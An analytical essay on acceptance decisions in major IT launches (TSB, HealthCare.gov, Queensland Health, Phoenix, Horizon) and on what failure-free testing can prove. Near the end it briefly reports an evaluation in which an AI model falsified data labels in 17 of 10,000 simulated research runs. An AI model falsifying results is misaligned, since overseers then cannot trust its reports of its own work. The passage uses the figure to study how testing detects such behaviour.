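TSB moved most of its operations over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but internet and mobile banking failed and many customers could not access their accounts. Customers who could not get through by phone went to branches, where the systems were also failing. Going back to Lloyds's platform was practically impossible. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB did not return to normal business until 10 December. It received 225,492 complaints in the first year and paid £32.7 million in redress. The Bank of England announced that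 the two regulators that investigated had fined the bank a total of £48.65 million.

### From suppliers' letters to a paragraph for the board

Sabis relied on 85 suppliers with which TSB had no contracts. Eleven provided services that counted as critical or important under the outsourcing rules, and Sabis regarded four of them as critical.

In the spring of 2018, TSB asked Sabis for assurance that the platform would meet the agreed service levels. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) on Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, describes what happened to Sabis's answer as it was passed up within TSB.

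| Date | From and to | What they stated | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–10 April | Four critical suppliers to Sabis | They were ready, though three of the four listed unfinished tasks or tests | |
| 5 April | Sabis to Abarca | The platform would be ready by 19 April. A few tests remained. Three suppliers were confident, and Sabis expected the fourth to be | The suppliers' own letters |
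| 17 April | Abarca to the board | Sabis "is prepared", and its confirmation is reliable | Sabis's letter, the unfinished work and the suppliers |

Each step looks fairly harmless. Three of the suppliers replied within about a day of Sabis's request, and Sabis truthfully reported that their replies were positive. Abarca then covered the matter in one paragraph, which ended "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." He had not checked whether Sabis had critically examined its suppliers' statements. Sabis's letter was in an online store of evidence, but not in the board's papers.

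The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' safety and soundness, described the letters as partly statements of good intention or expectation, when TSB needed statements of fact about completed work. By the time the message reached the board, the only sign of this was the verb tense. Abarca wrote that Sabis was prepared, then that it "will have performed" its obligations and "will be ready" for the rest. A director would have had to read very closely to notice that the second sentence was a forecast.

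Sabis finished its outstanding tests on 17 April, the day Abarca signed, and TSB had been talking to Sabis and the suppliers throughout, so some of the reservations may have been out of date by then. But Abarca did not ask for a new letter from Sabis or further formal confirmation from the suppliers, so the board had no document showing which of the unfinished tasks had since been completed. The regulator later fined him but did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. TSB later hired the law firm Slaughter and May to review the migration. Williams (2019) reported on that review in *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown*, writing that the bank's technology chief had failed to alert management to problems with the system after an "ill-judged" assessment.

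The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) on TSB itself lists several reasons the bank had to look harder at Sabis. In October 2017 a monthly risk report warned the board that TSB still could not understand its exposure to the services Sabis would provide, including those from Sabis's own suppliers. By February 2018 Sabis had not finished setting up its system for managing suppliers, and it asked to borrow an experienced person from TSB to get the basics done in time. Some services, such as cash machines and the mobile app, had already moved to the new platform, and all of these moves had run into problems, some of them caused by build faults that testing had missed. TSB did not formally reassess Sabis after any of this. According to Computer Weekly's *TSB neglected to assess capabilities of main IT provider*, Slaughter and May's explanation was that Sabis belonged to the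 same group, so TSB did not assess it as it would have assessed an outside company.

The confirmations also came too late for one of the decisions they should have informed. On 10 April, TSB's board decided to give up its fallback, which was to have another operator run a copy of Lloyds's platform. Sabis received the last supplier's letter the same day, and none of the attestations from TSB's executives was complete. The minutes record that the executives needed to give an overall assessment of whether the testing had been adequate. The board learned that it would not get this assessment until 18 April, the day it was due to approve the migration.

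### Testing one data centre out of two

The fault that locked out so many customers had a separate paper trail, in which the crucial reservation disappeared even faster.

The new platform ran in two data centres at once, an arrangement called active-active. A load balancer sent each customer to one of the two, where they were supposed to stay until they logged out. After the migration, some customers logged in at one centre but had their next request sent to the other, which had no record of them. They saw messages saying their session had expired.

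TSB originally planned to test performance with both centres running. A testing committee discussed this on 28 February 2018, and TSB initially decided to keep the plan. Sabis then proposed testing only one centre, because testing both would have shut down live services, including cash machines for three or four hours. TSB accepted this proposal. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that TSB did so informally, outside its own procedures and without recording the decision.

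TSB's staff thought that if one centre could carry the load, two would carry it easily. That reasoning is sound for capacity if the two centres are set up identically and work together, but a test of one centre cannot reveal a fault in how the two share customers. TSB assumed that the centres matched because specialist suppliers had built them, it had received assurances, and an outside firm had reviewed the infrastructure. It had not checked the configuration line by line, which would have been very expensive and was unlikely to catch an error. Testing with both centres running was a cheaper way to check that they matched, but TSB dropped that test because it already assumed they did.

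The final test report, 65 pages long, was circulated on the afternoon of 17 April. It showed that the tests had used one data centre, but presented this as good news because the tests had used only half the installed capacity and the live system should therefore do better. At 5.19 p.m., the day before the board met, the heads of the bank's business areas received a two-page memo summarising the report. The memo did not explicitly mention the missing test, and they relied on it when they attested that their areas were ready.

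The effect of the missing test is slightly uncertain. The Financial Conduct Authority thought testing both centres would probably have found the problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority more cautiously called the omission a lost opportunity to identify some of the faults.

Paul Pester, TSB's chief executive at the time, accused Sabis of having "rolled the dice" and complained that the decision "was kept from me and the rest of the TSB board" (BBC News, *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*). He is right that it did not reach the board, but TSB's own IT staff had accepted the proposal, and the regulators' account does not suggest that they were hiding it. They saw the choice as a technical matter that carried no risk, so they had nothing to report. In one respect this is more troubling than concealment, because a rule that staff must report every known risk would not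 have helped when nobody involved had recognised this one.

### Signatures that depended on each other

Twelve executives were to attest that their parts of the bank were ready. Their attestations were identical, apart from Abarca's extra paragraph about Sabis. Originally, each executive was to review the evidence for their own area, including evidence that the system could handle the load. Testing ran late, and on 9 February 2018 they agreed on a shortcut in which the IT function would confirm which performance requirements it had tested and the others would sign on that basis.

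The board had twelve signatures on performance but only one source of evidence. An outside consultant had reviewed the attestation process, but before this change, and nobody appears to have explicitly told the board about it.

On a troubled project, approval from the strict signatory in the first section raised the chance of readiness from 30% to 81%. If a second signatory also approves after making their own equally good check, with errors unrelated to those of the first, the chance rises to about 98%. If the second signatory only reads the first one's memo, it stays at 81%, however many more people sign on the basis of that memo.

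TSB also had two internal teams whose job was to challenge the executives. Risk Oversight, which was independent of the business areas, supported going ahead in its opinion of 17 April but noted "only a few gaps" in its coverage. The gaps included some of the most important checks: performance testing, the repeat testing of functions after later changes to the code, and the trial of the whole service in live conditions. The executives had also asked the team to finish its work by 8 April, so as not to distract people who were very short of time, and it appears to have made no further observations after that date. The other team, the bank's internal auditors, compared the final test results with other records but did not look at the underlying data. The board took comfort from the two opinions, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found no sign that the board had specifically discussed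 these limits on 18 April.

In one case, TSB's reliance on attestations was close to circular. The bank never obtained full designs of the infrastructure that Sabis had built. An outside adviser warned in March that TSB also had very few records of how Sabis had tested it, which made performance testing more important. On 17 April the bank decided to tolerate these gaps until after the migration, partly because it could rely on the attestations. But the attestations were based on performance tests that had covered only one data centre.

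### The dispute over defects

Slaughter and May and TSB also disagreed about how many known defects the platform had when it went live. According to Tech Monitor, the law firm counted 5,359 open defects on 10 April, 840 of them in the two most serious classes, and 4,424 at launch. TSB counted 4,396 in its own analysis but said only 98 of these applied to the migration. Slaughter and May replied that the bank had reached the lower figure by wrongly excluding several major categories.

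The two totals differ by less than 1%, so the dispute is about which defects mattered. Some exclusions would be reasonable, because a list of defects in a large system can include requests for missing features, and a bank can open safely without some of them. But excluding almost 98% of the list is a much stronger claim, and TSB made it after the failure, when a small number was in its interest. Slaughter and May complained that it had waited two months for direct access to the defect records and then still struggled to extract complete data.

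BBC News reported that Slaughter and May found more than 2,000 defects relating to testing were open when the system went live, and that the board had heard about fewer than half of them, only 800, before the launch. These figures use a narrower definition than the 4,424, so the 800 should not be read as a share of that number.

None of these counts would have revealed the fault in how the two data centres shared customers. A defect list contains only faults that somebody has found, and TSB accepts that its testing did not find this one. The board would have been right to press hard for the true number of defects, but it could have received an accurate answer and still approved the migration.

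### TSB's evidence that it was ready

TSB's board had more to go on than one man's word. In a statement published with Slaughter and May's review, TSB (2019) cited nine successful dress rehearsals and transition events, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, detailed sessions with the board, and written and oral assurances from suppliers. Outside experts had judged the programme's governance rigorous. The bank argued that nothing the directors saw suggested customers would suffer as they did.

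This was real evidence, but much of it didn't show whether the platform would work once all customers were using it. The dress rehearsals were practice for moving the data in the time available, and on the weekend itself the data was moved correctly, to the penny. The transition events involved simpler services that relied on fewer suppliers. The pilot could show whether an employee could log in and make a payment, but its 1,600 people were equivalent to about 0.03% of TSB's 5.2 million customers, far too few to show what would happen when the rest started using the platform.

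IBM, which TSB called in during the first week of the crisis, gave the board an early assessment on 29 April, according to the Jersey Evening Post. IBM said it had seen no evidence that TSB had applied "a rigorous set of go-live criteria". TSB replied that IBM had been there for only three days and was offering very early hypotheses, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*.

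TSB has a point about that finding. Not having seen acceptance criteria after three days is weak evidence that there were none, and TSB did have them. It had drawn up a grid of 20 cells covering areas such as applications, infrastructure and data, with questions for each cell and a store of supporting documents. The weakness was in how it answered some of the questions. IBM's more specific criticism has held up much better: performance testing had not provided the necessary evidence of capacity, and TSB had lacked a way to test both data centres together. The regulators came to a similar view of the testing after more than four years on the case.

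### HealthCare.gov

At TSB, one contractor was at least responsible for combining the parts into a working system. For HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, the agency in charge (CMS) took on that job itself. CGI Federal built the main application, where people would compare and choose plans. QSSI built the login system and a hub that checked applicants' details against government databases.

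On 10 September 2013, three weeks before the launch, CGI Federal told a House subcommittee it was confident that it would deliver what CMS had asked for, and QSSI said it expected its hub to be ready. When the companies returned to Congress on 24 October, with the website in serious trouble, neither really withdrew those claims. Cheryl Campbell of CGI Federal maintained that her company's part had been ready and blamed the first bottleneck on the login system. Andrew Slavitt, speaking for QSSI's parent company, defended the hub and pointed to CMS's late decision to make visitors open an account before they could look at plans.

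The contractors' September and October accounts could both be largely true. A member of Congress listening in September would have heard two confident contractors and might well have inferred that the website would work, but neither had promised that. In October, the companies said that CMS was responsible for testing the whole service, that this testing had begun only in the last two weeks before the launch, and that they would have liked months of it. Campbell added that the decision to launch was CMS's, not her company's.

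CMS had warnings about the service as a whole. In the spring of 2013 the consultancy McKinsey reviewed the project for the government and warned that requirements were still changing, that the schedule left too little time for end-to-end testing, and that no single person had the authority to make decisions. Senior officials received briefings on these findings, so the warning reached them more or less intact, unlike the reservations at TSB, but the launch date did not change. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that CMS staff did not fully pass on some warnings and that managers did not act on others.

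The security reservations also reached Marilyn Tavenner, in the memo supporting the authorisation she signed. But she received no comparable document stating plainly that nobody had shown the whole service could work with the public using it.

Tavenner had the formal authority to stop the launch because she ran CMS. After interviewing 86 officials, staff and contractors, the HHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the most critical failing was the absence of clear leadership, which delayed decisions, left people unsure of their tasks, and kept CMS from recognizing how bad the problems had become. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in July 2014. It found that CMS had postponed a review of the marketplace's readiness from March to September 2013, and had then launched without the required approvals and without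 verifying that the system met its performance requirements. A review in March could have changed the plan, but by late September the main decision left was whether to miss a widely known launch date.

After the launch, CMS stopped letting each party answer only for its own part of the project. Its staff and the contractors began working as a single team regardless of employer, which people on the project called a "badgeless" culture. Within two months, the site could handle heavy use. CMS also brought in outside experts and focused on the most urgent problems, so it is hard to say how much working as one team contributed to the recovery.

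### How reservations get lost

In both cases, people with limited knowledge made limited statements, and someone higher up read them as covering the whole service, which can happen without anybody lying.

Part of the problem is that small risks add up across many suppliers. Suppose that each of Sabis's 85 suppliers is 99% likely to be ready, that the service needs all of them, and that their failures are unrelated. The chance that all 85 are ready is then 0.99⁸⁵, or about 43%. For TSB to be 99% sure that all of them were ready, each would have to be about 99.99% likely to be ready. Real suppliers differ in importance, and a bank can open without some of them, so the true figures would be less alarming. But the calculation also leaves out the connections between the parts. One of those connections failed at TSB, and the fault could have gone unnoticed even if every supplier was right about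 its own equipment.

Reservations are also lost when reports are summarised. A manager who turns ten pages into one will always keep the conclusion that the system is ready, because that is the reason for writing the summary, but will naturally drop reservations about anything that seems minor or nearly finished. If a reservation has a 70% chance of being kept in each summary, which seems quite high, it has only a 24% chance of reaching the board after four summaries.

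The way people ask for confirmations also matters. TSB asked Sabis for "comfort", and Sabis replied with an expression of confidence. Sabis would have found it much harder to reply that way if TSB had asked for a list of the tests not yet run and the date each would finish. The Prudential Regulation Authority's criticisms of Abarca suggest that he could also have attached Sabis's letter to his own attestation, asked for an updated letter once the tests were finished, and insisted on hearing what Sabis and its suppliers had done instead of what they expected to do.

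The memo recommending the migration already ran to 972 pages, so sending the board more documents would probably not have helped. A single page listing what nobody had tested would have been more useful, with "both data centres running together" near the top.

Even then, the directors might not have seen why it mattered, since TSB's own specialists had not. Pester said that he and the board would never have gone ahead if they had known, but that is easy to believe in hindsight. They would have needed someone who understood the platform, had no part in building it, and had the job of asking what a test of one data centre could not show. TSB's consultants produced more than 40 reports on parts of the programme, but according to Slaughter and May, as quoted by Computer Weekly, the board "did not take independent advice on the project as a whole".

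## How acceptance criteria are relaxed as a launch date approaches

TSB's directors did not know that a test of their new platform had been skipped. The officials who launched a hospital payroll system in Queensland in 2010 and a federal payroll system in Canada in 2016 knew far more about what their systems could not do, but they changed the criteria for readiness and launched anyway.

If managers relax a criterion every time a system misses it, unready systems pass as often as ready ones, and nobody can tell from an approval whether a system is ready. But the certificate looks the same as one for a system that met the original criterion.

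### Queensland Health's payroll

Queensland's health department needed to replace LATTICE, the ageing software it used to pay its roughly 78,000 staff. The supplier had announced it would stop supporting LATTICE in mid-2008, and IBM contracted to deliver a replacement by 31 July that year. The new system went live on 14 March 2010, after ten aborted attempts. The Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry (2013), led by the retired judge Richard Chesterman, later determined how the system had passed its tests.

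The test plan sorted defects into four grades. A Severity 1 defect, or "showstopper", disabled a whole function and had no workaround. Severity 2 covered major faults, including any that made someone's pay wrong. Severity 3 covered minor faults with a workaround, and Severity 4 covered cosmetic faults. The project had to resolve every known Severity 1 and 2 defect before user acceptance testing could begin, and again before it could end. In effect, this was a sensible rule against launching a payroll system known to pay people wrongly.

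The project missed its conditions at four checkpoints and passed through all of them.

| When | Condition set in advance | State of the system | What managers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | Process Sunday's pay run within 8 hours and Monday's within 6 | Sunday's passed, but Monday's had taken over 10 hours | Let IBM through with an action plan |
| May 2009 | No open Severity 1 or 2 defects before the third phase of acceptance testing | Numerous Severity 2 defects open | Started the phase |
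| September 2009 | The same, before the fourth phase | 11 Severity 2 defects open | Started the phase |
| December 2009 | No open Severity 1 or 2 defects at the end of testing | 26 still open a month later | Rewrote the condition |

In May 2009 the project board also agreed to drop all its existing terms, including "severities" and "defects", and to ask only whether something was a "Go-Live problem". James Brown, a senior official at CorpTech, the state's IT agency, testified that this was meant to simplify the terms. Chesterman rejected that explanation because the test plan already defined them.

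Two months later, Brown co-wrote a briefing reporting that Queensland Health, IBM and CorpTech had agreed to move some Severity 2 defects into a class called "Severity 3, Priority 0". IBM could then fix them by the end of the next round of testing instead of before it began. The briefing gave no reason for the new grades except that everyone had agreed to them. When Chesterman asked Brown what had satisfied him that the new grades were right, he cited the people who had taken part in the working group that reviewed the defects.

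David Manfield, a project expert who gave evidence to the inquiry, thought regrading a defect was generally acceptable if the project documented the change and the board considered it. A workaround can make a fault less urgent, but he pointed out that someone still has to fix it. He was greatly concerned, however, about regrading on this scale in a project of this size.

Judging defects one at a time is part of the danger. Suppose 26 defects are open and each independently causes an error in one pay in a thousand. Each alone would affect about 78 of Queensland Health's staff, and a working group could fairly call that minor. Together they would cause errors in about 2,000 pays every fortnight, which payroll clerks would have to find and correct by hand.

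### What the acceptance testers warned

The testing firm KJ Ross ran the acceptance tests, and its test manager Brett Cowan oversaw the fourth and last phase. The third phase had found 1,003 defects, 691 of them major. After months of repairs, the fourth found 1,007, including 805 major ones and 14 showstoppers.

IBM objected that raw counts were misleading because testers had also logged duplicates and mistakes. The counts did include such entries, but too few to help IBM's argument much. Cowan estimated that about 20% of the logged defects were false or duplicates, and IBM's own testing manager, Mark Dymock, put the figure at about 24% for Severity 2. By either estimate, at least three quarters were valid. TSB's later exclusions, by contrast, removed almost 98% of its defects.

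A better objection was that many of the faults were not IBM's. The company used "defect" to mean a failure to meet a requirement that the customer had told it about, and Queensland Health had been slow and careless in describing its complicated pay rules. Who caused a fault affects who should pay for the repair, but it has little bearing on whether the system was ready, because a nurse is underpaid whether IBM miscoded a rule or was never told about it. Cowan's testers ran realistic pay scenarios and checked whether the pay was correct.

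Cowan was just as worried about what nobody had tested. IBM had last run a full test of the system in early 2009. Its programmers then changed a great deal of code, and IBM retested the parts it thought the changes had affected. Cowan wanted a complete retest. He testified that IBM's John Gower told him at every stage that system testing had been signed off and that they would not go back to it.

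As a result, acceptance testing became a search for basic faults, when it should have given users confidence in a finished product. It covered only about 60% of the production scenarios, and Cowan expected the other 40% to contain defects too. The project had also decided early on not to run a full parallel test, which compares the old and new systems' calculations of the same pays, and it did not reconsider as defects accumulated.

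In his final report of 27 January 2010, Cowan said the state could either delay the launch until after a full system test or go live with many defects whose number and effect he could not estimate. Manfield told the inquiry that he had never seen "such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project".

But in December, a contract amendment called Change 208 had already replaced the criterion that should have stopped the launch. The system now could have no open Severity 1 defects and needed a "comprehensive management plan" for everything else, and the same amendment deemed it to have passed.

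### The decision to go live

The management plan was mainly a list of faults to work around by hand or fix later. Janette Jones, who ran the payroll operation, complained in January that it had far too many items and that some had not been analysed. A February status report marked the plan green, with a note that staff might not be able to do all the work in time.

At 6 a.m. on Sunday 14 March, the project's directorate met and recommended going live. An hour later the project board, which included officials from Queensland Health and CorpTech and an IBM manager, met by telephone. Adrian Shea, who chaired it, recalled asking each person in turn and hearing no dissent. The directorate had advised in writing that "predefined criteria have been met", which was true of the criteria as the project had rewritten them but not of the original ones.

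The managers went ahead mainly because they feared that LATTICE, the old software, would collapse and leave tens of thousands of hospital staff unpaid. They also faced delay costs of about A$1 million a month, an exhausted team and new pay agreements that LATTICE might not be able to handle. These reasons deserve some weight, because if waiting would have been as harmful as a bad launch, the launch threshold from the first section was only 50%, and a fairly doubtful system could have met it.

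Chesterman thought the managers had never established how harmful waiting would be. Philip Hood, whose CorpTech team looked after LATTICE, testified that the team would have kept supporting the software because it had no other option, though he worried about a fault it might not be able to repair. Jones thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but she expected a restart to take up to two years. The danger of waiting was therefore real, but nobody had seriously looked for ways to reduce it. Chesterman concluded that any rational assessment would have led the managers to defer the launch.

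If the board launched the new system because it considered the old one, LATTICE, more dangerous, it should have recorded a waiver that said so and acknowledged that the new system was likely to pay some people wrongly. The board would then have had to compare the two risks in writing, and later readers could have challenged the comparison. Rewriting the criterion let the project avoid both the written comparison and any challenge to it.

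The first pay run looked like a success, largely because it did not yet involve corrections to earlier pay periods. The second and third runs did, and the problems multiplied, with many staff receiving the wrong amount or nothing. The department had centralised its rostering at about the same time, which made matters worse, but Chesterman found that software faults had contributed materially.

Queensland Health had 650 payroll staff before the launch and 1,010 by May 2012. The inquiry put the cost of the system at about A$1.2 billion over the following eight years. IBM alone received more than four times the contract price. Queensland Health's director-general ended the contracts of two executives, Shea and Michael Kalimnios, who had been trying to raise concerns about the project since 2008.

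### Canada's Phoenix

In 2009, Canada's federal government began replacing its 40-year-old payroll system with Phoenix, which had to pay 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. The Treasury Board, which controls federal spending, approved C$155 million to build it. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), IBM told the department in charge in 2012 that the work would cost C$274 million. The three executives responsible for Phoenix cut the work to fit the budget instead of asking for more money.

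The executives in charge of Phoenix, the Canadian government's pay system, removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, planning to add the postponed ones after all 101 organisations had moved to the system. One of these functions was processing retroactive pay, which the government owes, for example, to someone who has been filling in for their boss. Cutting scope has the same effect as regrading defects, but it is harder to notice because nobody tests a missing function, so it never appears on a defect list.

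The department did not complete even the shortened list of functions. It had identified 984 that its pay staff needed at launch. Auditors examined 111 of them and found that 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20% had failed their tests, and the department had not retested them. About 46 functions in the sample, or 41%, were therefore either missing or had failed their most recent test. The department also never tested Phoenix as a whole system, and its pay advisers did not complete their final tests. Departments that took part in those tests told the auditors that the criteria for passing were unclear.

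A pilot might still have exposed the problems. The plan was to try Phoenix in one department while the old system kept paying everyone. In June 2015 the executives cancelled the pilot because Phoenix was unstable and had major defects in critical functions, and because they could not reschedule it without delaying the launch. Phoenix had in effect failed the pilot by being too unreliable to try in one department, but the executives treated this as a scheduling problem and kept preparing to launch it in all 101.

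They had also shortened the gap between the two stages of the launch from seven months to two. A staged launch helps only if managers have time to learn from the first stage and are willing to stop before the second.

The department hired S.i. Systems, one of two outside firms that assessed whether Phoenix was ready. Its reviewers concluded in January 2016 that the launch could go ahead on schedule, although testing was unfinished and they had raised significant concerns about security, future upgrades and the lack of tested contingency plans. The Phoenix executives had authority over the reviewers, helped to write their interview questions, and approved a list of interviewees that contained only project staff. A favourable review produced this way adds very little to what the executives already believed.

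The other firm, Gartner, reported to the Treasury Board's secretariat, which had hired it because departments were worried. On 11 February, 13 days before the launch, Gartner warned of a critical risk that Phoenix would not pay people accurately and on time. It recommended starting with a few departments that had simple payrolls and running the old system in parallel. The secretariat sent these findings to the department before the launch, but the Auditor General of Canada found that the executives did not consider them. When the executives briefed their deputy minister on 18 February, they left out important problems. The deputy minister had no independent source of advice, because the department had set up the project so that only the executives could provide information about it.

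The auditors doubted that the executives fully understood how bad the problems were, so the executives may not have been hiding what they knew. The executives had dashboards showing that departments were ready, although their own department could not explain how it had calculated some of the measures. The checklists behind those dashboards included warnings that hundreds of employees might get the wrong pay or none.

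Phoenix went live in 34 organisations on 24 February 2016 and in the other 67 on 21 April. A year later, about 51% of employees had an error in their pay. By June 2017 the backlog had reached more than 494,500 requests, and the government had over C$520 million in pay errors to correct. The causes included both the software and an overloaded new central pay office, which could handle about 69,000 employees' files but already had 92,000 before the launch. The executives then doubled that number.

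The government had expected Phoenix to save C$70 million a year. Instead, the system has cost several billion dollars, and ten years after the launch the government still relies on it while preparing a replacement.

### The Post Office's Horizon

Some acceptance decisions cause harm much more slowly. In 1999 the Post Office was deciding whether to accept Horizon, a branch accounting system built by ICL Pathway, a Fujitsu group company. Counsel to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2022) described one of the project's logged "acceptance incidents", in which poor training had left branch staff unable to complete their cash accounts, a basic part of the job. On 10 August 1999 Bruce McNiven, who directed the programme for the Post Office, wrote to ICL Pathway that the training was still inadequate and that his own field staff were having to supplement it. The Post Office accepted Horizon that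 September, with further work due on the outstanding problems.

Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted after Horizon showed money missing from their branches. By 30 September 2026, the government had paid more than £1.7 billion in compensation to 14,000 people, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

It is not settled how much of this began with the acceptance decision. The inquiry's first volume, as quoted in The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, criticised Post Office managers who "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". They did this over many years, and a better acceptance test in 1999 would not necessarily have made them more honest about later faults. The volumes covering Horizon's early history have yet to appear. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in July in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*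 that he was still months from finishing, and the volumes had still not appeared by late November, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

### The EU's Entry/Exit System

Refusals to declare a system ready sometimes stop a launch. The EU's Entry/Exit System records the fingerprints and faces of non-EU visitors on short stays and replaces their passport stamps. Under the 2017 law that created it, the European Commission could set a start date only after the agency running the central database had declared a comprehensive test successful and the participating countries had confirmed that their own arrangements worked.

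The Commission planned the launch for 10 November 2024. France, Germany and the Netherlands did not declare themselves ready, and in October the Commission dropped the date. Unlike Cowan and Gartner, these countries could block the launch, because it legally required their confirmation. They would also have had to deal with the queues at their own airports if the system failed. Refusing caused relatively little disruption because border officers could keep stamping passports, whereas Queensland's managers believed they had no such fallback.

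The EU then changed the criterion. The original law required every country to start everywhere at once, so one unready country could hold up the rest, and any serious fault would appear at every border on the same day. In 2025 the European Parliament and the member states passed a new law allowing a gradual start. The system started on 12 October 2025. Countries had to register 10% of border crossings at first, then 35%, and all of them by 10 April 2026. Officers kept stamping passports in the meantime, and countries could suspend the system where queues became too long.

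In December 2025 the airport association ACI Europe reported waits of up to three hours at peak times during the staged start, and Portugal suspended the system at Lisbon airport for three months. Such queues at a low registration rate suggest that a full start a year earlier would have gone badly, though nobody can be sure. They don't show that the three countries were wrong to refuse in 2024. The gradual start let Portugal switch the system off at one airport without stopping it across Europe.

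### When a criterion should change

Queensland had clear criteria written down in advance, as reformers usually recommend. Chesterman concluded that if the parties had kept to them, the system would never have reached a launch decision. Writing the criteria down did not help because the managers under pressure to launch could change them. Change 208 needed only the agreement of the state and IBM, and both wanted the project to end. The EU, by contrast, needed a new law, which took months of public debate.

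Changing a criterion is sometimes justified, because people write criteria early, when they know least about the system. A rule that no Severity 2 defect may remain open could delay a payroll for 78,000 people over a fault that affects five of them, even if a clerk could easily correct their pay by hand. Very rigid rules can also make the records less accurate, because managers who cannot change the rule will be tempted to change defects' severity grades instead, as Queensland's managers did in July 2009.

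A useful test is whether the reason for changing a criterion would have been convincing before anyone saw the results. When the Monday run proved too slow in Queensland's pay-run test, IBM's project director, Bill Doak, proposed moving most of the processing to Saturday and leaving a smaller run for Monday. If payroll staff could have worked to that timetable, the old six-hour limit would have lost its purpose, and replacing it would have been reasonable. But the managers let IBM proceed five days later without first establishing that staff could do so. They cited IBM's action plan and their own confidence that the run time would fall.

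Whoever approves a change to the acceptance criteria should not benefit from an early launch, or should at least stand to lose if the launch goes wrong. This condition is hard for AI developers to meet because they often set and revise their own safety thresholds.

The simplest protection is to report results against the old criterion as well as the new one. Queensland's board could have been told that the system met the revised condition but failed the original, with 26 serious defects open and 40% of the pay scenarios untested. The members might still have voted to launch, given their fear of LATTICE, but they could not have said afterwards that the system had simply met its predefined criteria.

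## How much failure-free testing can prove

The space shuttle flew 24 times without losing a crew before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would have been about a 5% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. The record was therefore too short to show whether the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 or the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was closer to the truth.

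### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a proportion p of occasions, and that the occasions are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean run would be very surprising, so a clean run is a reason to reject large values of p. The usual convention is to reject any value that would have produced a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

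(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. They call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

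| Clean tests | Failure rate still possible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

The middle column gives the highest failure rate consistent with the tests, not an estimate of the actual rate. A chatbot that completes 10,000 test conversations without a failure might never fail, or it might fail in 0.03% of conversations. That would be 300,000 failures a day if people held a billion conversations with it daily.

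For a machine that runs continuously, testing is counted in hours instead of individual tests. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years for a single machine.

Small tests can easily miss a real problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the outside evaluator Apollo Research put the model through a simulated research task 10,000 times and found that it falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a test of only 500 runs would have had a 43% chance of finding no falsification.

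### What a prior adds

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate were above the bound, fewer than one in 20 such test runs would finish without a failure. A decision-maker would rather know how likely the rate is to be above the bound, which also depends on their prior, meaning what they had reason to believe before the tests.

If someone has no idea of the failure rate and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, then after n clean tests, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹ that the rate is above x. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper bound on the rate of about 3/(n + 1), almost the same as the earlier bound. The chance that the next use fails is 1/(n + 2).

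A more optimistic prior has the same effect as extra clean tests. A prior proportional to (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ matches the beliefs of someone who started out considering every value of p equally likely and then saw b − 1 clean tests, and the bound becomes 3/(n + b). Someone who believes, after 10,000 clean hours, that a system fails less than once in a billion hours must have started with a prior equivalent to nearly three billion clean hours, so the testing supplies about three millionths of the evidence.

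The result also depends on how often the fault would show up. Suppose there is an even chance that a system contains a serious fault, and it then passes 10,000 tests. If the fault would show up once in 1,000 uses, the chance that the system is free of it rises from 50% to 99.995%. If it would show up once in a million uses, the chance rises only to 50.2%. In that second case, 99% of systems with the fault would pass the tests, so passing is as weak a signal as approval from a signatory, in the terms of the first section, who approves 99% of unready systems.

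### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA's Langley Research Center made the best-known argument that some reliability targets are too high to verify by testing. They considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just met this target would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Waiting for one failure would take more than a million years with a single copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They noted that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

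Developers fix each bug they find and test again, and "reliability growth" models use the improvement so far to predict how reliable the latest version is. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to under 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, the testing would take from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

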